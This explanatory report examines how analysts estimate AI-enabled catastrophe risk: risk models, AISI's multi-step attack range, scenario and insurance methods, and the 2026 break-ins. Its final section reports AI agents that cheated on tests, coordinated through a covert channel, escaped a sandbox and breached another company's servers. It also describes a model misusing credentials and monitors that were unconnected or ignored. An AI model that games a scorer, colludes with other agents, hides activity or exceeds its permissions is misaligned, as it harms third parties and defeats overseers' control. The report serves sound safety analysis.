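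That comparison was possible because researchers can measure clicks directly. Yearly damage is much harder to check, as the disputed costs of the 2017 worms show. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, recorded about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This fourfold rise is consistent with a large effect from AI, but the count doesn't separate AI from other causes. Separating them will become harder as attackers adopt AI routinely, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

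Backtesting can still catch large errors. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses don't visibly change, analysts know to review the model. This works for common crimes such as phishing and ransomware, which produce thousands of cases a year. It is of little use for rare attacks such as sabotage of a large power plant. Accurate predictions about common crimes support predictions about rare attacks only if the same reasoning applies to both.

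Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs are most worth researching. The analyst varies one input across its plausible range and sees how much the total changes. In the worked example at the start of this section, if the chance of breaking in without AI could range from 0.7 to 0.9, the yearly damage would range from $35 million to $45 million. If the damage per success could range from $0.5 million to $8 million, the total would range from $10 million to $160 million. More research on break-ins would then be nearly useless until someone had better figures for damage.

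Sensitivity analysis of SaferAI's nine risk models showed that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty, so no single study would narrow the result much. Sensitivity analysis also can't detect a missing factor. A risk model's results can be stable because it leaves out one that would make them vary.

Trials of single steps provide evidence from outside the risk model. Researchers can give novices a hacking exercise, let half of them use AI, and compare the difference in success with the experts' figure for that step, much as the 2025 biology trial did for laboratory work. But as SaferAI's researchers point out, nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack espionage targets, and a trial measures only the AI models that exist when it takes place.

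Even if each step passes such a trial, the risk model may combine them wrongly. The workshop report warns that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an analyst doesn't know whether AI gives a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of success at each, with both equally likely. If the three uncertainties are unrelated, the average chance of a complete attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If one underlying ability decides all three, the chance is either 0.2³ or 0.8³, and the average is 26 per cent. The expected damage is then more than twice as high, although the estimates for each step are the same.

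SaferAI's method captures some of the dependence between factors. It links every factor to test scores, and each run of the simulation takes all its numbers from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates are used together. Modelling the dependence in full would be a large task, because ten factors form 45 pairs. The workshop report notes that the added uncertainty might cancel out the benefit, and gives this as a reason to keep risk models small.

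Participants largely agreed that the field should build several risk models of the same danger from different assumptions. An estimate deserves more confidence when the models agree on it, and any disagreement can be traced to the assumptions that matter. Two models might give very different damage totals and still rank three defences in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. The report compares this with weather forecasting, where forecasters combine several computer models and give more weight to those that have predicted best. They can work out those weights because they see each day whether they were right, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

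Agreement between risk models also means little if they aren't independent. Two teams that use Cybench and consult the same few specialists will share many errors. The field is small. John Halstead, who co-wrote the GovAI estimate for worms, reviewed SaferAI's report. Members of the SaferAI and Berkeley teams wrote the workshop report that compares their own two proposals.

Analysts can also list every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, and look for events that would overturn one. Most participants preferred to update a risk model after such an event instead of on fixed dates. For example, the column for "current" AI in SaferAI's results describes an AI that can do 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench tasks, the best available in October 2025, so any more capable model makes that column out of date. Analysts also need to monitor the assumption that attackers will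 adopt AI faster than defenders, which is harder.

None of these checks reveals a scenario that nobody thought to include. Nine kinds of attack are a small part of what criminals and states can do, and workshop participants warned that adding up such scenarios gives something like a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is enough for comparing defences, but showing that an AI model is safe requires an upper bound. The sum is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, and SaferAI's could be, because they assume that attackers face no safeguards and that defenders never improve.

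### Testing a whole attack

Having an AI model attempt the entire chain removes some of the doubt about multiplying steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network for this, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The AI has to carry what it learns from each machine to the next, unlike in capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time.

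In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its success rate was 73 per cent on expert-level, single-skill challenges that no AI model could complete before April 2025. In May a newer version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

With ten attempts each, the two results are compatible with no improvement. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for the first and from about 26 to 88 per cent for the second. Other evidence points to progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newer version got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no AI model, including the earlier Mythos, had done before.

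The success rate of a long attack chain is very sensitive to small changes in the reliability of each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing 3 attempts in 10 would require a success rate of 96.3 per cent at each step, and completing 6 in 10 would require 98.4 per cent. An improvement of about two percentage points, which a test of single skills could easily miss, would double the number of complete attacks.

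The steps don't seem to be equally hard, though. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Mythos completed 22 steps on average across the ten attempts in April. Three attempts completed all 32, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard, the failed attempts would have averaged about 12. Seven failures are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the main obstacles come late in the attack. A test of the whole chain can reveal this pattern, which a single probability for "moving between machines" would hide.

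The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* adds that setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concludes only that Mythos can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own, once someone has gained network access.

Defenders could make a large difference. If they had a 2 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, the chance of a complete attack would fall from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance at each step, it would fall to 6 per cent. These detection rates are invented, and an AI model trying to avoid detection might act more carefully, or take longer and fail more often. AISI is building ranges with active defences, which should provide real figures.

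The result could also be too low for some attackers. Mythos might have done better with more computing power, and a criminal can try hundreds of networks and needs to breach only the weakest one. The range measures only one factor in SaferAI's formula, the probability that every step succeeds, and only for one poorly protected network. It doesn't measure how many people would try, how often, or how much damage they would do.

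### What the EU Code asks for

Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice calls for risk modelling, and a separate part covers estimating the size of a risk. According to the workshop report, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying them, and specialists disagree about which methods qualify.

The phrase could mean the best published method. SaferAI's is a plausible candidate, but SaferAI advises readers not to base decisions on its numbers. The phrase could also mean what leading developers do, which would set a low standard, because the companies that SaferAI graded publish no estimates of this kind. Or it could mean the standard of nuclear power and aviation, which no AI developer can yet meet. Specialists also disagree about whether to use fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks, and two teams that used different methods for the same danger would have trouble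 comparing their results.

Some participants thought that developers should build at least the basic risk models themselves, and that outside evaluators should use their own information to test and challenge those models. They also wanted to separate the organisations that help a developer from those that audit it. Outsiders need to see a model to challenge it, but a detailed account of how an attack would succeed could help an attacker. The workshop report therefore recommends releasing general findings widely and giving the detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. A developer that follows this advice could meet Measure 3.3 with a risk model that the public cannot check.

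## Attacks without precedent: scenario writing and its critics

Most of SaferAI's nine risk models start from crimes that are already common. But nobody has yet killed large numbers of people with an AI model's help, so analysts of such an attack have no baseline. Some instead write scenarios, detailed stories of how the attack might unfold. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) calls this "possibilistic" thinking, because it focuses on the impact of unexpected events rather than their probability, and warns that it is prone to many biases.

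### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, planners assume that something has already gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical major terrorist attack made possible by AI. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, described the work in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group picked one of the more dramatic ways AI could cause harm, identified current threats and weaknesses, and worked through probable scenarios. They hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if it happened, to help people learn from it quickly enough to prevent a second. Casper says this year's break-ins by AI agents did not prompt the project.

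He expects the harm to come through biological, chemical or cyber means, the three dangers that developers and government institutes already watch most closely. He expects the attacker to use an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most, he says, far less than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. An attacker could also download one of about 15,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that users have already modified to stop them refusing requests.

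Casper sees "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now", but he gives no probability. He is more confident about cyberattacks than about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and no major incident so far. He does mention an attack in India in which someone had consulted AI models about toxins such as ricin.

For closed models, he recommends that developers filter hazardous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse cleverly disguised requests, monitor conversations, and restrict users who keep asking about biohazards. He accepts that this makes a model less useful for legitimate virology. He considers the full set of measures very secure and says no known attack defeats it. Open models have far fewer reliable safeguards.

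Leading companies may not be using the full set. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Its examples are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, which companies may guard against less carefully than biological weapons.

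### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The pre-mortem covers terrorist incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper says the group took these thresholds from AI laws. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds to define "catastrophic risk", which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to that much harm in a single incident. The model must also have played one of several listed roles, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

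Legislators chose these numbers and have changed them. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
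| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, amended | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| Pre-mortem | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |

SB 53 is broader than the pre-mortem in that it does not require a terrorist, but it counts only damage to property, so it may exclude some losses that the pre-mortem includes. Most of the measured cost of the NotPetya worm, for example, was revenue lost by the victims' customers and suppliers, and lawyers could dispute whether lost revenue is lost property.

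The law is precise about severity but gives no number for probability, so a developer has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is "foreseeable and material", much as engineers have to decide which accidents are credible.

The threshold also applies only to a "single incident", so fifty attacks that each killed 20 people would not reach it, even though they would kill 1,000 people in total. Some terrorism specialists expect harm of roughly this kind. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Homeland Security Newswire article describes its author's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had used leading AI systems to make bombs deadlier and to study failed attacks. None of these cases had amounted to a mass-casualty attack.

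In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Fewer expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon or a transport accident. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about the probability of the attack in the pre-mortem.

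### Dark Speculation: who does what

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to attach numbers to scenarios. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who studies regulation. The proposal divides the work between two groups:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
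3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts on a new one.

A story sets out which humans or AIs act and in what order. Ideally it includes a point where a different action would have prevented the loss. One example has five steps, from a terrorist's first use of a chemistry AI to the release of a nerve agent on public transport. Officials who read it might decide to monitor access to laboratories or certain requests to AI models.

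Carpenter and his co-authors sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their estimate covers only the observed and the imagined:

expected loss in a year = sum of (λ × ξ) over observed risks + sum of (λ × ξ) over imagined risks

Here λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss per event. For an observed risk, λ is the number of past events divided by the years of observation, but for an imagined risk the underwriters choose the value themselves.

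Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of AI-related disaster has cost $2 billion once every five years, or $0.4 billion a year. The underwriters then judge that a power-grid scenario would happen once in 100 years and cost $50 billion, and that a biological one would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $200 billion. These add $0.5 billion and $0.2 billion a year, bringing the total to $1.1 billion. An analyst who looked only at the past would report $0.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for an analyst who has a probability π of thinking of each scenario anyway. On average, this analyst misses a share (1 − π) of each scenario's expected yearly cost, which is (1 − π) × λ × ξ.

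The formula produces this apparent gain in accuracy by measuring the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the truth. Carpenter and colleagues admit that an imagined catastrophe offers "no reality check". They treat the underwriters' mistakes as random errors that average out to zero, which makes the estimate less certain but doesn't bias it. If the underwriters had instead overstated both frequencies tenfold, the total would be $7.4 billion when the right answer was $1.1 billion, and the analyst who ignored the scenarios would have been closer.

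### The terrorism-insurance precedent

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) recommends an AI version of an exercise that the US Treasury has run since 2016. Each year the Treasury describes an invented terrorist attack, and insurers calculate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the calculated losses totalled more than $240 billion. At least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism-insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

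The Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses but not probabilities. The exercise therefore covers only consequences, as the 1957 reactor study WASH-740 did, and its record supports only the half of the Dark Speculation proposal that concerns consequences.

Probability is also harder to estimate from this kind of story. One scenario placed a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular day. Such detail helps insurers, who can look up which nearby buildings they cover. But the probability of that exact attack is practically zero, so an underwriter would have to decide how wide a class of attacks the story represents. *Dark Speculation* leaves open which details matter for that decision.

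Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would restrain exaggerated fears because it gives less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The Treasury exercise can't do this because nobody in it judges plausibility. A separate group of sceptical underwriters might do so if asked for probabilities. But the mathematics in *Dark Speculation* assumes that the underwriters' error in estimating frequency shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. The error is at least as likely to grow, because the largest events are the least like anything underwriters have priced.

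### Events that nobody has listed

Each new scenario moves one event from the unknown group to the imagined one. The formula leaves out the events that remain unknown, so its total is at best a lower bound on the risk, as is the sum of SaferAI's nine scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who use this method may become overconfident and underestimate what remains unknown. An AI system working against its overseers might also favour harms they had not imagined, so the agency might have to keep some scenarios secret. The method also excludes, by design, harm that builds up gradually, the kind CSIS expects from terrorists' use of AI.

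The agency should commission another scenario as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it, but applying this rule would mean guessing the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet.

### Severity and probability

Describing a terrible outcome in convincing detail does not make it more likely. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the threat of human extinction distorts decisions, because almost any sacrifice seems acceptable in comparison. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance to 8. The outcome is equally severe in all three cases, so the argument for large sacrifices depends on how likely extinction is.

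The article applies this to a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. According to the article, the possibility deserves investigation, but strong evidence is needed before anyone acts on it.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers ask analysts to examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind claims about it. They say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent years studying claims of environmental catastrophe. They criticise a 2025 RAND study on whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered extinction through secretly produced greenhouse gases plausible. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to produce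 those gases couldn't also build more warheads. The objection is fair, because RAND treated industrial capacity as fixed in the nuclear scenario but not in the greenhouse gas scenario.

Fears of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction have a poor record too. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The letters included the words "Death to America" and seemed to show that terrorists now had such weapons (CTC Sentinel, 2026). The FBI eventually concluded that a US government biological weapons researcher had sent them. *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* (Homeland Security Newswire) says that terrorists produced only crude versions of these weapons in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but that AI and synthetic biology may now make the old fears realistic.

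The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* is more sceptical. It finds little evidence so far that AI has greatly improved terrorists' abilities, and notes that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones.

### Why the atmosphere could not catch fire

In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared two rates. The reaction could sustain itself only if

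energy released by the reactions > energy lost by the heated air

over the same period. Their calculations showed that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first atomic test went ahead in 1945.

Physicists could put bounds on both the energy gained and the energy lost. Air is mostly nitrogen, and its density is known. Two nuclei that fuse release a fixed amount of energy, and the density and temperature of the gas limit how often nuclei collide. A physicist who doesn't know what share of collisions leads to fusion can assume that all of them do, which gives an upper bound on the energy released. Hot gas also radiates energy, which gives a lower bound on the loss. If the upper bound on the gain is below the lower bound on the loss at every relevant temperature, the fire cannot spread. Nobody needs to list the ways it might start, because however it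 started, it would have to gain more energy than it lost in order to spread.

No known inequality of this kind applies to every AI-enabled attack. Unlike nitrogen, attackers can use other tools or a newer model, which a test score doesn't account for, and they change their plans when defenders block a route. Some partial bounds exist. A worm can't infect more computers than there are, and the number of warheads RAND counted limits how many people a nuclear war could kill. But each bound limits the severity of only one kind of disaster. As the Breakthrough Journal essay points out, a nuclear war too small to cause extinction could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

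Homeland Security Newswire uses this history to ask for more evidence from people who warn of catastrophe, but the history also supports asking AI developers for evidence. In 1942, the scientists developing the bomb investigated the danger themselves until they could rule it out. By that standard, AI developers would have to show that a catastrophe can't happen or is improbable enough, and a lack of evidence that it will happen would not suffice.

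### Long stories and many routes

People can misjudge scenarios in both directions. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. Every step is more likely than not, so the story sounds convincing, but the chance that all five succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17 per cent.

Adding another detail can make the story more vivid, but it can't make it more probable.

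Now suppose that there are twenty different routes to a disaster, each with a chance of only 1 per cent. A reader could reasonably dismiss every one of them. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 per cent.

The answers change if the events are connected. For the first row of this table, 70 per cent is the overall chance of each step, without regard to the others:

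| | Independent | Events coincide as much as possible | Events coincide as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 70%, all necessary | 17% | 70% | 0% |
| Twenty routes at 1%, any one sufficient | 18% | 1% | 20% |

Twenty scenarios that all depend on the same thing, such as a single group obtaining a single open-weight model, are little more than one scenario. *Dark Speculation* doesn't settle how to treat them. It defines the losses in a category of risk as a sum over all its scenarios, but divides by the number of scenarios when it calculates the analyst's error. If each scenario has a 1 per cent chance of happening, averaging twenty separate routes gives 1 per cent, although the chance of at least one happening is about 18 per cent. Adding up twenty versions of the same route gives 20 per cent, when the chance is still about 1 per cent.

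The figure of 1 per cent is also a guess. If each route had a chance of 0.1 per cent, the total would be 2 per cent. Few people could say whether an event that has never happened has a chance of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, yet the difference changes the total ninefold. If the list contained only half of the routes and each had a chance of 1 per cent, the total would be 33 per cent.

### The scenario writers' reply

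Analysts who rely on experience miss whatever has not happened before. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination" (cited in Semafor, *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, 2026). The economist Thomas Schelling had made a similar point in his 1962 foreword to a book about Pearl Harbor, where he remarked that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable (cited in Lidovky.cz, *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence*, 2026).

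Scenario writers can also argue that their work is useful without an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and would prevent a tenth of a $50 billion loss. It pays for itself if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 1,000 a year, so officials need only judge whether the risk is higher than that. This argument works well for cheap precautions, but it gives much less support to halting the development of a technology, where the cost is enormous and the decision depends on the probability. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say that a horrific imagined outcome should not automatically lead to the most restrictive response.

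### Evidence before the event

An observation supports a scenario if it is more likely when the scenario is realistic than when it isn't. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into how often people try, how often they succeed, and how much harm follows. Researchers can partly check each of these before a catastrophe happens.

Attempts are the easiest to observe. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, an increase that came from human skill rather than AI. A similar rise in small AI-assisted attacks would be a warning of larger ones. The Boko Haram interviews are some evidence that a violent group uses AI when it can, although outsiders would struggle to verify what former members remember. If capable open-weight models were available for years and investigators found almost no attempts to misuse them, that would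 count against the scenarios.

The plans that the Government Accountability Office obtained are weak evidence that an attack would succeed, because the 2025 laboratory trial showed how little good written advice can help novices in practice. A trial in which novices completed the hardest steps with an open-weight model would be much stronger evidence. If skilled testers with every advantage repeatedly failed at one essential step, that would be good evidence against a scenario until a better model appeared.

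The absence of an attack is also evidence, but its strength depends on the forecasts being compared. Suppose one person gives a 50 per cent chance of a major attack within a year and another gives 2 per cent. After a year without one, the odds in favour of the first person's view fall by about half. If they had said 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the same year would lower the odds by less than 1 per cent.

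Casper makes one forecast that could soon prove wrong. He says open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If none has by the middle of 2027, his estimate of the gap was too short. His broader claim about a major attack, that "Something's eventually going to happen", has no date, so it can't be proved wrong however long the world goes without one.

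## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of earlier risk assessments

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) got out of a hacking test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. Nobody can check an estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but outsiders can compare this smaller, related failure with what OpenAI and METR expected, because both had assessed the danger from such models only weeks or months earlier.

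### The break-ins

The test, ExploitGym, consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to get a hidden flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. To measure its models' full capabilities, it left out many of the safeguards it applies for customers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July, and intended each one to work alone. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unusually persistent internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

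Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

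Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval of about 4 to 15 per cent).

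### What the assessors had said beforehand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) assesses the safety of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models shortly before their release. OpenAI treated all three as "High" in cybersecurity but below its top level, "Critical". A model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and parts of an attack, but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

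These ratings measure capability, not the probability that something will go wrong. The risk model behind them mainly covers misuse. OpenAI wrote that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the chain. It had in mind a human attacker using the model, and the barriers include scans for suspicious patterns across conversations and classifiers that monitor the model's answers. No human attacker was directing the ExploitGym agents, and they ran without the classifiers.

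OpenAI had also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep its instructions. It had the model continue real coding sessions by OpenAI staff in a simulated environment, and graded the model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol showed level 3 behaviour more often than its predecessor, though OpenAI said the absolute rate was low. In one case the model searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine to keep a job running. Level 4 covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen any from this model.

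On the day OpenAI published this assessment, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to its package store. The final version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), has the same ratings. It is dated 9 July, one day after agents again reached the internet.

Anthropic had assessed harmful action by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as a distinct risk in a separate *Sabotage Risk Report*, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy in March. The report covered only that model, so it was not a forecast for later ones.

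The closest thing to a forecast came from outside the companies, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, and it expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

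### Prediction and event compared

The OpenAI incident is the better one for a detailed comparison, because both OpenAI and METR have published long reports on it.

| Factor | Earlier assessment or barrier | In July | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High, below Critical; no complete attack on a hardened target | Agents broke into live systems at Hugging Face | Underestimated for agents working together; unclear for one alone |
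| Motive | Oversteps more than its predecessor, at a low rate (OpenAI); plausible (METR) | Hundreds of agents left their task in order to cheat | Foreseen in kind, underestimated in extent |
| Network access | No direct internet access from the sandbox | Agents got out through the package store | Foreseen, but the barrier was too weak |
| Isolation of the test | Sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested | Agents reached other OpenAI systems | Cannot be judged from public documents |
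| Coordination | Models trained to cooperate through an approved tool | 1,200 agents built their own channel | Apparently absent |
| Detection | Monitors that read a model's reasoning | Those monitors were not running on this test | Underestimated |

OpenAI's two documents are hard to reconcile on capability. In June OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets, but in August it wrote that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The June rating can still be defended on the grounds that the internal model did most of the work and that some agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products offer. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated one of the intrusions and copied some private data.

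The rating was for a model, whereas the attack was the work of many agents that shared what they found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps and that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working out each one. Working alone, it has a 1 in a billion chance of completing the attack. If a thousand agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in a million. But if they share every discovery, the chance that somebody works out a given step is

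1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 per cent,

and the chance that they find all three is 0.63³, or 25 per cent. A test of single agents would not reveal this difference. METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own task at risk.

OpenAI was broadly right about motive. Finding credentials and using them without permission, as GPT-5.6 Sol had done with a colleague's job, is a smaller version of what the agents did to Hugging Face. The low rate was less reassuring than it sounded because OpenAI runs so many agents. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a safety test of 1,000 runs has a 10 per cent chance of showing this. In 20,000 runs, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one agent starts a board, which the others can then join. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.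 Others recognised that it was outside their task but carried on. One of these dropped its objections when another agent posted "GO", as if that were authorisation.

The network controls and the isolation between agents failed from a common cause. OpenAI had built controls against unauthorised internet connections and had separated the agents from one another, but both barriers depended on the same package store, which all the agents could reach and which had internet access. E. P. Epler warned reactor designers about this kind of dependence. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each purpose.

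METR's forecast was fairly accurate. The agents were not exactly a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them itself, but OpenAI neither knew about nor permitted what they were doing together. Their hold on its systems was also fragile, since OpenAI shut the tests down soon after it understood what was happening. But METR wrote "plausibly" without giving a probability, and the word could cover both 10 per cent and 60 per cent, so nobody can score the forecast properly.

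METR's own testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, concentrated on capability because METR considered it a more important limit than motive on catastrophic loss of control, at least for current models. In the July break-ins, within two weeks of publication, the agents' willingness to leave their task mattered a great deal. This does not refute METR's view, because no catastrophe followed.

### Three chances to stop

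The chance of stopping an agent in time is a product of three probabilities:

chance that a monitor covers the activity × chance that it raises an alarm × chance that someone then stops the run

In its June assessment, OpenAI measured how well a monitor can infer what a model is doing from its written reasoning, which is mostly evidence about the middle factor. In July, the first factor was zero for these monitors because OpenAI had not connected them to the ExploitGym runs.

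Other monitors did raise alarms. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a security tool reported unusual network traffic, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline and repaired it, but its leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages, and testing resumed two days later. Only an alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. The main finding of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is that the company missed or failed to act on these signs.

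OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the investigators already knew what had happened and had improved a monitor's ability to find exactly this kind of behaviour. The claim also covers only the alert, not whether staff would have acted on it, and the alarm of 27 June had changed nothing. OpenAI has therefore added a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

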